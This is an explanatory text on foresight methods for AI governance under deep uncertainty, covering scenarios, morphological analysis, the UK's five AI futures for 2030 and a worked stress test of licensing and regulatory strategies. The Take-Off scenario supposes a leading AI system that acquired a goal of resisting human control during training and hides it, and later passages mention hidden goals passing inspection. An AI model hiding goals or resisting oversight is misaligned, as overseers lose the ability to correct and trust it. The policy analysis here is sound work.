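# Foresight methods for stress-testing AI governance strategies: scenarios, robust decision making, signposts, adaptive pathways and backcasting

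## Deep uncertainty and what it does to policy planning

Foresight methods are structured ways of preparing a decision for many possible futures instead of one forecast. Their users stress-test a strategy, meaning a set of actions to carry out now or if certain events occur, by checking how it would perform under different assumptions about the world. They pay most attention to the conditions in which it fails. Military planners, water agencies and climate analysts developed many of the methods. Scenario planners write several descriptions of the future and try a strategy in each. In robust decision making, analysts use computers to do something similar over thousands of futures. Planners can also decide in advance which observations will change a plan (signposts and triggers), lay out the order and timing of decisions (adaptive pathways), reason backwards from a desired future (backcasting),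 or have people play the other actors in a game.

Governments and companies seem to need such methods for decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. A legislature that wants rules in force before some capability appears has to draft them while specialists disagree about whether the capability is two years away or twenty.

The technical name for this condition is deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, gave the definition that the field still works with. A decision is deeply uncertain when analysts do not know, or the parties to the decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

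1. the models that describe how the main forces, including the decision maker's own actions, produce outcomes;
2. the probabilities to attach to the uncertain quantities in those models;
3. how to value the outcomes.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a current page from the US research organisation that published the 2003 book, repeats the three parts almost unchanged. The words "cannot agree on" mean that a decision can be deeply uncertain even when everyone in the room feels sure of the answer, because their answers differ.

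The dispute over World3 is an example of disagreement over models. Researchers ran this simulation in the early 1970s for the Club of Rome (a group of businessmen, statesmen and scientists), and it projected that economic growth would exceed the Earth's capacity within a century. Economists objected that the model had no prices, so scarcity could not push anyone to use less or find substitutes. Other critics pointed out that a modeller using the same equations in the late nineteenth century would have forecast a similar catastrophe for the twentieth, because they could not have foreseen the Green Revolution in farming. More data would not have settled the dispute, since nobody can check a model of the coming century against results.

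Disagreements about AI policy can concern models, probabilities or values. One dispute over models is whether a licence requirement would slow a reckless developer or move the developer abroad. People who share a model can still disagree about how likely it is that AI systems will soon do most AI research. Two officials who agree on both points may still disagree about how much delay in useful medicine to accept for a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

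### Risk, uncertainty and the unlisted

Economists have drawn a related distinction since 1921, when Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty. Risk covers cases where someone can calculate the odds, as a motor insurer does from past accidents, and uncertainty covers cases where no one can. Deep uncertainty is broader than Knight's uncertainty because it also includes disputes over values and cases where each party assigns its own odds. In *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel distinguish uncertainties that probabilities can handle from those they cannot. They place doubt about the structure of the model and experts' inability to agree on the probabilities in the second group.

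Walker had worked out a finer scale in 2003 with other co-authors. It runs between two extremes, complete certainty and total ignorance, and a later version has these steps:

| Level | What the analyst knows | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The future is clear enough that measuring the doubt seems unnecessary | One forecast, with small changes to the inputs |
| 2 | Probabilities for the outcomes, or for a few alternative futures | Choose the option with the best average result |
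| 3 | A short list of plausible futures, without probabilities | Scenarios, and a fixed policy that does acceptably in most of them |
| 4a | Many plausible futures, with models, probabilities or values in dispute | Stress tests over many futures, and plans that can change |
| 4b | Only that something important is unknown | Monitoring, and readiness to adapt |

Deep uncertainty, or level 4, has two sublevels. At 4a, the parties can list the possible futures, such as AI progress stalling, continuing or accelerating, and one country leading or several. At 4b, the future that arrives may be one that nobody listed. A stress test cannot include a future that nobody has imagined. A deliberately wide search makes an important omission less likely, but people may mistake the long list it produces for a complete one.

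### "Predict, then act" and how it fails

Conventional decision analysis follows a procedure known as "predict, then act". The analyst forecasts the consequences of each option, then puts a value on each consequence. Where the consequences are uncertain, the analyst multiplies each value by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and recommends the option with the highest total. Lempert and colleagues grant that this is the only logically consistent basis for a decision where its assumptions hold, and that it has worked well in finance and engineering. They object to the first step, because errors in the forecast carry through to every later step.

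Deadlock is a typical failure when planners need agreement on a forecast before they can compare policies. Political actors understand which assumptions favour which policies. Lempert and colleagues expect contending parties, in climate policy for instance, to choose the probabilities that best support the position they already hold on ideological or financial grounds, and the available evidence rarely rules those choices out. The process then stalls at the forecast, and opponents can block a policy by casting doubt on the prediction behind it, without discussing the policy's merits.

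The opposite failure is overconfidence, where everyone accepts one forecast and plans for it. Most of the studies that forecast passenger numbers for the Channel Tunnel left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferry companies. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, traffic had still not reached the forecast level, and the shortfall was ruinous for the project's finances. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) give an example from AI in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. Terence Tao, one of the world's best mathematicians, expected the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical questions, to "resist AIs for several years at least". OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25 per cent of them, where earlier models had managed 2 per cent. A government that had based its timetable on Tao's forecast would have been late.

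### Whether AI qualifies

Specialists' forecasts about AI differ enough to make the case for deep uncertainty plausible, but different kinds of disagreement need to be separated first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median forecast for when this will happen,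 if it does, was 2050.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, which published the detailed scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, forecasts a much earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group judges that events are moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in its scenario. These forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible and that no government slows it down.

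*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) adds figures from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Language models drafted this RAND review, and researchers checked it.

| Source | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 |
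| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, if progress keeps 75% of the scenario's pace | Automated Coder | Mid-2027 |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one author's overall view | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| 2023 survey, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| 2023 survey, in Sarma and colleagues | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

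Much of this spread comes from differing definitions rather than disagreement. Someone could expect an Automated Coder in 2028 and AGI, as the institute defines it, in 2045 without contradiction. The two figures from the 2023 survey are 69 years apart because one concerns what machines can do and the other also requires the economy to use them. Even when the definition stays the same, the wording of a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

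But forecasters still disagree considerably when they use the same definitions. The institute also asked a question that left little room for differences in definition. It asked when an AI model will succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, on a benchmark maintained by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. In an earlier tournament that the institute ran on existential risks, experts and superforecasters argued for months, with incentives to persuade each other, but their estimates of the risk from AI did not converge. Convergence Analysis, a research group, cites this as a reason to supplement forecasting with scenario planning.

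Disagreement about the present is part of the trouble. The AI Futures Project offers a simple model in which U is the factor by which AI currently speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies, and the excess, U − 1, doubles every d months. The time until U reaches the Automated Coder level U* is then

d × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)].

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, assumes U = 2, d = 5 months and U* = 20, which gives about 21 months. He regards U = 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and that value gives about 44 months. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4, which gives about 13 months, though the group suspects that employees overestimate. Estimates of how useful these tools are today therefore change the forecast date by more than two and a half years, even with the same doubling time and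 exponential form.

Relying on the single best forecaster would not remove the uncertainty either. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half of the total variation in the institute's expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to uncertainty within each expert's own answers, so the experts would still be very unsure even if they all agreed. Individual views also change quickly, and in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) records that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later over the course of 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

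On this evidence, AI policy meets the first two parts of the definition. It also meets the third, because Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept identical forecasts and still weigh security risks against innovation differently. Some aspects of AI are still predictable, and Sarma and colleagues find real predictive signal in trends in computing power, which follow from hardware economics. The deep uncertainty is about what that computing power will produce and what society will do with it.

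### What complexity theory asks of regulators

Kolt and colleagues give a reason to expect the uncertainty to persist. They treat AI and the companies, markets and infrastructure around it as a complex system, whose interacting parts produce behaviour that nobody can predict from the parts alone. Training error falls smoothly as developers add computing power, yet particular abilities can appear suddenly. Models learn from text that earlier models wrote, so errors can compound. A defect in one widely used model reaches every product that relies on it. By the time regulators understand such effects properly, it may be too late to do much about them.

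The paper derives three requirements for policy from this. Regulators need to be able to intervene early and at scale, which may mean automating oversight where human reviewers cannot keep up. Rules have to adapt as information comes in. Regulators should also require less evidence to act where harm could spread fast. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard based on interim test results, without waiting for a study that establishes the exact probability of harm.

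The third requirement, the contentious one, rests on an asymmetry: when harms cascade, the damage from delay multiplies, whereas the burdens of early intervention often only add up. Border closures early in a pandemic are the model case. The asymmetry is plausible for an AI system that runs a power grid but less obvious for a rule that holds back research, since forgone discoveries can compound too. Kolt and colleagues leave testing their thresholds in specific settings to future work. The EU's AI Act provides for changes to its list of high-risk uses without specifying what information should prompt one. Kolt and colleagues think such openness may be an advantage, because no rule-writer can anticipate every contingency. Not everyone will share that view, and the drawback is that nobody knows beforehand when the regulator will act.

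### Three strategies for one government

Three simple hypothetical strategies illustrate what these demands mean for a national government. Under *early licensing*, frontier AI developers need a licence starting next year. Under *triggered regulation*, companies have reporting duties now, and the government prepares stricter rules that take effect when AI systems cross set capability thresholds. Under *voluntary commitments*, the government relies on companies' own safety policies and existing liability law.

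Early licensing takes effect soonest and is based on the least information, so it looks best if dangerous capabilities arrive quickly and worst if they never arrive. Triggered regulation depends on its thresholds, and someone must be able to tell in time when they have been crossed. Voluntary commitments have few drawbacks if companies keep their promises under competitive pressure, but leave the government with few tools if they do not.

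A defender of "predict, then act" will object that deep uncertainty is not a special case, because planners can always assign probabilities. The defender will add that anyone who chooses a strategy is betting on something, and that it is better to state the bet than to hide it. A practical worry, familiar from climate research, is that if experts decline to give probabilities, less informed people will supply their own.

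The objection is strong for a single decision maker but weaker when several people have to decide together. Suppose, using invented scores out of 100, that early licensing would score 70 if AI advances fast and 40 if it advances slowly, while voluntary commitments would score 10 and 80. The economics ministry puts the chance of fast progress at 20 per cent, which gives weighted totals of 46 for licensing and 66 for voluntary commitments. The security ministry puts it at 60 per cent and gets 58 and 38. Both ministries have assigned a probability and reasoned correctly, but they favour different strategies, so the cabinet still has no decision. Averaging their probabilities to 40 per cent does not help, because both strategies then score 52.

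It does help to ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion, as Lempert and colleagues recommend for any analysis that uses them. Here the conclusion changes at 40 per cent. The ministries can now argue about whether the chance is above or below that figure, or look for a strategy that both can accept either way. Probabilities are still useful in this approach, but they enter only after the analysis has narrowed the uncertainties that matter to a few, so no one has to accept anyone else's probabilities before the discussion can start.

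### Vary the futures, watch and adapt, or start from the goal

Planners who accept that they face deep uncertainty have three broad ways to respond, and they can combine them.

Planners can test a plan against several different futures. In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate by electric transmission; another expected a three-hour working day. Nobody at the time could have told which of them to believe, but anyone with a plan that held up under all the descriptions would not have needed to. Scenario planners usually work with three or four futures, and the UK government has used a small set of scenarios for AI. Computer methods use hundreds to millions. Lempert and colleagues argue that with either approach, leaving out a future that turns out to matter is a worse mistake than including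 one that proves impossible.

Planners can monitor and adapt by starting with actions that make sense now and deciding in advance what evidence would lead them to change course. Sarma and colleagues suggest that any plan that assumes slow progress should be reassessed once AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own or automate more than half of AI research. Triggered regulation, a strategy of this type, depends on the warning arriving early enough to act on, and Kolt and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it always will.

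Or they can describe an outcome they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. Convergence Analysis argues for doing this in AI governance with "theories of victory", which are accounts of how the world might avoid an existential catastrophe. It reasons that a strategy to reach one outcome is easier to design than a strategy to avoid many. People who disagree about dates and probabilities can sometimes agree on an outcome to aim for, but they may want different outcomes if they disagree about values.

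## Scenarios: building a set of futures and testing strategies in them

Before planners can test a strategy against several futures, someone has to write the futures. A scenario is a described future, or a group of similar futures, that serves for such tests. Most planners build a set of scenarios in roughly five steps:

1. They choose the critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the decision and that nobody can predict with confidence.
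2. They set the extremes of each one, such as AI progress slowing sharply or accelerating.
3. They combine the extremes, so that each combination is the skeleton of a possible future.
4. They remove the combinations that make no sense.
5. They write a narrative for each future they keep, explaining how the world got there and what living in it is like.

The critical uncertainties identified in the first step must lie outside the decision maker's control, because anything the decision maker can choose belongs in the strategy. Convergence Analysis, which calls these factors "strategic parameters", points out that something one actor has to take as given may be within another's control. For example, a large government can help write international safety standards, while a start-up can only wait to see whether they appear. A scenario set that suits one of them may therefore mislead the other.

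Some scenario sets are very small and vary only one uncertainty. The economist Anton Korinek used three scenarios: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about 5. The AI company Anthropic used optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases for how difficult it is to make AI safe. Convergence Analysis combines the two lists into nine scenarios to explain why planners consider uncertainties together. Someone who considers only the date might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in 5, but if safety turns out to be easy, the same person might want the benefits sooner. A planner who looked at one uncertainty at a time would miss this reversal.

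### Grids and morphological analysis

A common format is the two-by-two grid. The planner picks two uncertainties, takes two extremes of each and writes a scenario for each of the four combinations. Readers can remember four scenarios and easily see how they differ. The drawback is that every other feature of the world has to follow from those two uncertainties or receive little attention.

*The future of AI* (2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses two axes: whether AI that automates research brings rapid progress or progress levels off, and whether a single dominant actor or many competing ones develop advanced AI. It has five core scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), one more than the four combinations of those outcomes, and each has two endings. In Plateau, a leading company stakes its future on one enormous training run. In one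 ending, the run disappoints and AI settles into a cheap, useful tool. In the other, it succeeds, a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers are using uncensored copies within months.

The axes are a guide for readers, though. The Centre for Future Generations built the set using general morphological analysis, which can handle more than two dimensions. The analyst lists the important parameters, gives each a few possible values, generates every combination and removes the inconsistent ones.

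The centre's team kept nine of 25 candidate parameters, choosing those that could change a major decision and were as independent of each other as possible. The team dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, and public backlash because it mostly affects other parameters, such as the chance of a treaty. It then gave each of the nine a definition that an observer could check. For instance, "automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold, and a "clear front-runner" is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors.

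Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, too many complete futures for anyone to judge carefully. The team instead looked for parameter values that do not fit together, two or three at a time. Nine parameters form 36 pairs with four possible settings each, so checking every pair takes 144 judgements. Rejecting one of these settings removes every future that contains it, which is 128 futures, or a quarter of the total. For example, the team rejected a US–China arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not make AI a national security priority until AI research was automated. This is debatable, since governments have already used export controls on AI chips.

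The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories and showed them to 20 outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry. The first draft assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Some reviewers thought a long stand-off was more plausible, so Arms Race now has one ending of each kind. The team also added numbers to the scenarios. The computing power of the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. The team advises readers to compare such trends across scenarios rather than rely on any single figure.

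Morphological analysis covers more possible futures than a grid and makes planners state which combinations they reject. But it relies on many small plausibility judgements that few readers will check. A grid may be the better choice when two uncertainties dominate, as they might for one company or one narrow rule.

### The UK government's five futures

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science, has published two sets of AI scenarios built by combining morphological analysis with expert workshops. It wrote the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, quickly in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit and published it in April 2025. The second, *AI Scenarios 2030*, followed in June 2026 and explains how the method worked.

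In 2023 the team consulted over 70 experts and settled on five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Taking two extremes for each gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and discarded implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, so the selection does not indicate which futures they thought most likely.

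The 2026 revision has six uncertainties, because reviewers wanted to separate how widely people use AI from how it affects jobs. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The ends of the scale are the lowest and highest outcomes the office considers plausible for 2030, so AI with a capability score of 1 is still substantially more capable than the AI of 2026. High scores for access and security mean that AI is widely available and safe.

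| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These are rough judgements. An annex to the same document gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.

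In *Slow Burn*, progress slows after 2028 as computing power and good data run short. AI writes nearly all code but still struggles with open-ended work, and most of the jobs that disappear are junior. A fall in AI share prices temporarily slows growth. Defenders generally keep pace with attackers.

*Open Frontier* has the same level of capability but different owners. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, come close to the best closed ones, and Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe. Businesses and criminals both get cheap AI. Attackers generally outpace defenders, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then cause service outages.

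In *Augmented Growth*, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. People still supervise most tasks, many new jobs appear and unemployment stays stable. Dangerous incidents have pushed allied countries to agree on safety standards, but they cannot easily verify compliance.

In *Transformation Economy*, AI has the same capability, and two US companies hold nearly the whole market. Firms automate entire projects. Unemployment rises to recession levels, only half of the workers displaced by AI find new jobs, and most of the profits go abroad.

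In *Take-Off*, AI automates AI research, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the US government and leading US companies controls access to them. The leading system acquired a goal of resisting human control during training and hides this goal. It already runs critical systems.

The first four scenarios form two pairs, Slow Burn with Open Frontier and Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy, while Take-Off is unpaired. AI capability is the same within each pair, so a policy team can compare the two scenarios to see how much depends on ownership, adoption and cooperation.

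The office wrote the scenarios "policy off", meaning without any new UK policy. If a scenario already contained a licensing law, nobody could use it to find out what a licensing law would change. The office admits that a government that does nothing until 2030 is implausible. It is also hard to keep UK policy out entirely. In Augmented Growth, the allies that set safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs, so the scenario already includes some British policy. A team that tests a British licence in that scenario should ask whether the standards would exist without British help.

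The office does not assign likelihoods to the scenarios either. It says that doing so is outside its scope and argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. The five scenarios are also not mutually exclusive, and the world could mix them or move from one to another, so their percentages would not have to add up to 100. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each future seriously.

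Still, some of the office's wording implies probabilities. It describes the middle level of capability as a continuation of current trends, which many readers will take as the forecast. The office also expects, in its key findings, that a few companies will keep dominating the frontier, even though many companies and countries compete there in the Open Frontier scenario.

### How the 2023 set has aged

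Both sets have a 2030 horizon, so nobody can yet judge which scenario comes closest. But by 2026 people could see where the first set's range was too narrow.

Of the Government Office for Science's 2023 scenarios, the one with the least AI progress has held up worst. In that scenario, "AI Disappoints", capabilities improved only somewhat and more slowly than many had expected. The office's 2026 review cites METR's measurements of the length of software task that AI completes about half the time, which rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office replaced the scenario with "Slow Burn" because it judged that AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive.

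Other parts have held up better. "AI Disappoints" also described mixed uptake across society, which still fairly describes British business, where only about one firm in four uses AI and fewer than a third of employees in those firms do. In "AI 'Wild West'", many actors, including authoritarian states, ran moderately capable systems. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained competitor to Western models in January 2025, and China has since taken the lead in open-weight models. The 2023 document also predicted that a few large companies would dominate the frontier over the next few years, and they have.

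On geopolitics, no 2023 scenario scored above 3 for cooperation. Those low scores now seem justified, since the US government has moved away from putting safety first and the office regards international cooperation as increasingly fragmented. Yet the office included a scenario that scores 5 in its 2026 set, to balance risks and opportunities. In 2023 it had left out any largely favourable future because most of its experts believed that good outcomes would need government action.

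Scores can't be compared directly across the two sets because the capability scale has moved up. Open Frontier scores 1 for capability where its 2023 predecessor scored 3, but that doesn't mean it assumes less capable AI.

### When the combinations multiply

The number of combinations is the product of the number of values each uncertainty can take, so adding a yes-or-no uncertainty doubles it. Six uncertainties on five-point scales, as in the 2026 UK set, allow 5⁶ = 15,625 score profiles, and the office describes five of them. Convergence Analysis says people can reason through the combinations by hand for at most four to six uncertainties, depending on how many values each has.

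The legal scholars Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield reached that limit when they asked whether EU competition law would remain enforceable as AI advances. Their full study has four variables with three values each and one with six, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. They examined the variables separately instead, which left 18 values to consider.

A shorter version with six variables, Verfassungsblog's *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), gives a finding for each:

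- More capable AI makes enforcement harder, because companies could use it to conceal a cartel.
- Rapid progress also makes it harder. A fine that arrives years later does not bring back competitors that have already left the market.
- If computing power is the scarce input, enforcement is easier than if data or talent is, because regulators can measure computing power and order a company to sell some of it.
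- A system made of separate services is easier to monitor and break up than a single agent.
- One dominant developer makes it easier to prove market power, though it may also become too powerful to restrain.
- A developer that is part of a state, or acts like one, may claim immunity.

Hua and Belfield conclude that enforcement stays strong in many scenarios. But they consider each variable separately, so their analysis doesn't show how the variables interact. They find that a dominant developer helps the regulator and a state-backed developer hinders it, but these findings don't settle what happens when a developer is both dominant and state-backed, which is close to the situation in Take-Off.

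Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) had many more scenarios to choose from in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*. According to Convergence Analysis, they used 14 parameters, ranging from the type of AI system to the region that leads, with 47 values in all that combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. They asked experts for forecasts on each parameter, used computational morphological analysis to find four scenarios that best captured the clusters in the answers, and wrote a narrative for each. This is feasible because the number of pairs of values grows much more slowly than the number of complete scenarios. The 47 values spread over 14 parameters form only about a thousand pairs.

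Convergence Analysis cautions that the four scenarios can predict no better than the forecasts behind them. This is a problem because planners turn to scenarios when they have little confidence in forecasts. The survey might still be a good way to find out which futures experts have in mind, but for a stress test, the futures outside every cluster may matter more.

| Set | Uncertainties | Combinations | How the planners coped |
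|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 set | 5, with two extremes each | 32 | Removed incoherent combinations, then held a vote |
| Hua and Belfield's full study | 5, with three or six values | 486 | Examined each uncertainty separately |
| Centre for Future Generations | 9, yes or no | 512 | Rejected small groups of values, then merged similar futures |
| Kilian and colleagues | 14, with 47 values in all | 15,116,544 | Surveyed experts, then clustered the answers by computer |

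Clarke and colleagues, whose work Convergence Analysis also reviews, drew a diagram of how 26 parameters influence the probability of an existential catastrophe, rather than listing combinations of parameters. An analyst can then represent a strategy as a change to one of the parameters. But the diagram has to be right from the start, and there is little experience to check it against.

### Running the stress test

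To run a stress test, a team first states what its strategy has to achieve. It then takes one scenario as given, works through how the strategy would operate there, and records where it fails and why. The team repeats this for every scenario and compares the results. Actions that help in several scenarios are candidates for doing now, and a recurring weakness suggests a change to the strategy. The Government Office for Science also tells teams to ask who gains and loses in each scenario and which actions depend on persuading someone else.

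The office also recommends testing plans against sudden shocks. A policy that everyone expects to work may fail. For example, government and leading AI companies might agree on safety checks and then find that nobody can test a general system in all its uses. A trend that everyone expects to continue may stop, for instance if the big technology companies fall behind the frontier and cannot catch up. Something that nobody expects may also happen. The office gives a positive example, universal support for safety standards, which a plan built for a divided world might be slow to take advantage of.

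The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the UK scenarios for its own planning. It assumed that highly capable AI will exist, kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended them further into the future. It examined each under the same headings, including workforce, patient experience and equity, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether the results were credible. This gave the department more detail on the pressures that advanced AI would bring. But because it left out the two slow scenarios, it could not test how a health plan that relies on AI would fare if the AI fell short.

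### Three global strategies over two uncertainties

A published comparison of strategies for transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) applies the same idea at the level of the whole world. It covers three strategies:

- *Cooperative development*: several developers and governments build defensive technology, such as better cybersecurity, before dangerous AI spreads, with regulation and international agreements in support.
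- *Strategic advantage*: one country or a small coalition sets out to build advanced, safe AI before anyone else.
- *Global moratorium*: states agree to halt or greatly slow development beyond certain levels of capability until reliable safeguards exist.

The analysts vary the time until transformative AI arrives (under 5 years, 5 to 20, or over 20) and the difficulty of alignment. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and the analysts rate its difficulty from 1 to 10. At 1 to 3, current training methods are enough. At 4 to 7, techniques that are still experimental would work. At 8 to 10, alignment requires fundamentally new approaches or is impossible.

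Cooperative development does best when alignment is easy and timelines are long. With enough time, it is the best strategy at every level of difficulty, because research can continue and safer kinds of AI may appear. The analysts rule it out for very short timelines because the incentive to race is too strong. Strategic advantage becomes a stronger option when timelines are fairly short and alignment is moderately hard. When alignment is very hard, only a moratorium is viable unless timelines are long, because whoever won the race would be unable to control what they had built.

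The choice of strategy is less clear when timelines are very short and alignment is easy. The analysts give reasons to favour strategic advantage, to avoid falling behind a rival, but also a moratorium, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

These rankings are the analysts' judgements, not the output of a model or survey. The analysts also assume that all three strategies are possible and that the reader starts out indifferent between them, which they call unrealistic. They regard cooperative development as the easiest to bring about and a moratorium as the hardest. The map therefore shows which strategy would be best if a government could choose freely among the three.

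Some strategies do more harm than others if they turn out to be the wrong choice, and this may matter more to a government than the rankings. Cooperative development leaves room to change course. A country that seeks strategic advantage too early can start an arms race and destroy the trust that a later moratorium would need. A moratorium that only partly works could slow the most careful developers most, which may be worse than never attempting one. A government that does not know how hard alignment is has some reason to begin with the strategy that is easiest to abandon.

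### Three national strategies in the five UK futures

The same procedure works for the three example strategies. The example is a country in the UK's position that wants to prevent severe harm from frontier AI and still share in its benefits. In most of the scenarios the leading developers are American or Chinese, and a licence for domestic development would barely affect them, so we extend early licensing and triggered regulation to foreign models sold in the country. The verdicts in the table are invented for illustration.

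| Scenario | Early licensing | Triggered regulation | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Strained: companies pay for licences while AI does little serious harm | Holds: only the reporting duties apply | Holds: defenders keep pace with attackers anyway |
| Open Frontier | Fails: criminals download models that nobody has licensed | Fails: the harm comes from models below the thresholds | Fails: criminals have made no commitments |
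| Augmented Growth | Holds: licences can adopt the allies' standards | Holds: the prepared rules can do the same | Strained: nobody can compel a company that ignores the standards |
| Transformation Economy | Strained: licences cover safety but not unemployment | Strained: job losses cross no capability threshold | Fails: the government has no hold over two foreign companies |
| Take-Off | Strained: licences keep some unsafe systems out, but hidden goals can pass inspection | Fails: the rules arrive after critical services already depend on the system | Fails: companies drop their promises in the race |

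The most useful row is probably Open Frontier, where all three strategies fail for much the same reason. They target the companies that build the most capable models, while the damage comes from people using freely available models. The Government Office for Science raised this in its 2023 scenarios, noting that rules might have to cover anyone who develops or uses powerful open models. A government could add a second kind of threshold to triggered regulation, such as the abilities of the best downloadable model, spend more on defending hospitals and power grids, and then run the test again.

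Triggered regulation would need a different fix in Take-Off, with thresholds low enough for the rules to apply well before 2029. But the lower the thresholds, the more triggered regulation resembles early licensing and shares the strain that early licensing faces in Slow Burn.

Early licensing fails in one of the five futures, triggered regulation in two and voluntary commitments in three. These counts alone are not enough to rank the strategies, because counting treats the futures as equally likely and all failures as equally bad. An unnecessary licence in Slow Burn costs money, whereas a failure in Take-Off could be irreversible. The verdicts also depend on who writes them, and a minister who favours light regulation could fairly dispute several.

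### Missing futures and vivid ones

Critics of scenario planning object that a few hand-picked futures will miss some of the ways a strategy can fail. The AI scenario sets support this objection. In the 2023 UK set, two scenarios had the maximum capability score. One had freely available models and very poor safety, and the other had closed, fairly safe models. The office merged them into Take-Off, where access is limited and security is at its worst. No scenario in the 2026 set combines the most capable AI with open access, or with good security. A government that tested a licensing law only in these five futures would not learn how it performs when anyone can download a system that outperforms experts. The office also concedes that its scenarios generally link high capability to high adoption, and that law, culture or restricted access could break that link.

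Leaving out futures can also bias the result. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse because it judged misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the set small, not because it considered them unlikely. If a government used this set to test a ban on open-weight models, it would see futures in which the ban prevents a disaster but none in which it only takes away a useful technology.

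Defenders reply that people can think carefully about only a handful of futures, and that a small set is a starting point to which each team should add its own cases and shocks. They can also point out that finding a failure is informative even if the set is incomplete. The gap that Open Frontier exposed in the three example strategies is real, whatever other futures the office left out. But if a strategy holds in all five scenarios, it has passed only five tests, which is not enough to show that it is safe. When a problem can be modelled, scenario discovery uses a computer to search thousands of futures for the conditions in which a strategy fails. However, much of what matters in the UK narratives, such as public trust or a leader's willingness to believe a warning, is hard to model.

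The other common objection is that a vivid story seems more likely than it is. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but, if anything, less likely to come true exactly as written. If a scenario has six independent features, each with an even chance of coming true, the chance that all six do is 1 in 64. Real features are not independent, and the chance is higher if they tend to occur together, but a whole story can never be more probable than its least probable part.

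Vividness may also favour some kinds of future over others. When researchers showed the 2023 scenarios to members of the public, participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. The exercise was small and quick, and the finding may partly reflect the scenarios themselves, none of which was largely favourable. The finding is still a reason to be careful with a narrative like Take-Off, whose deceptive machine, leaked memo and arms race make a more vivid story than anything in Slow Burn.

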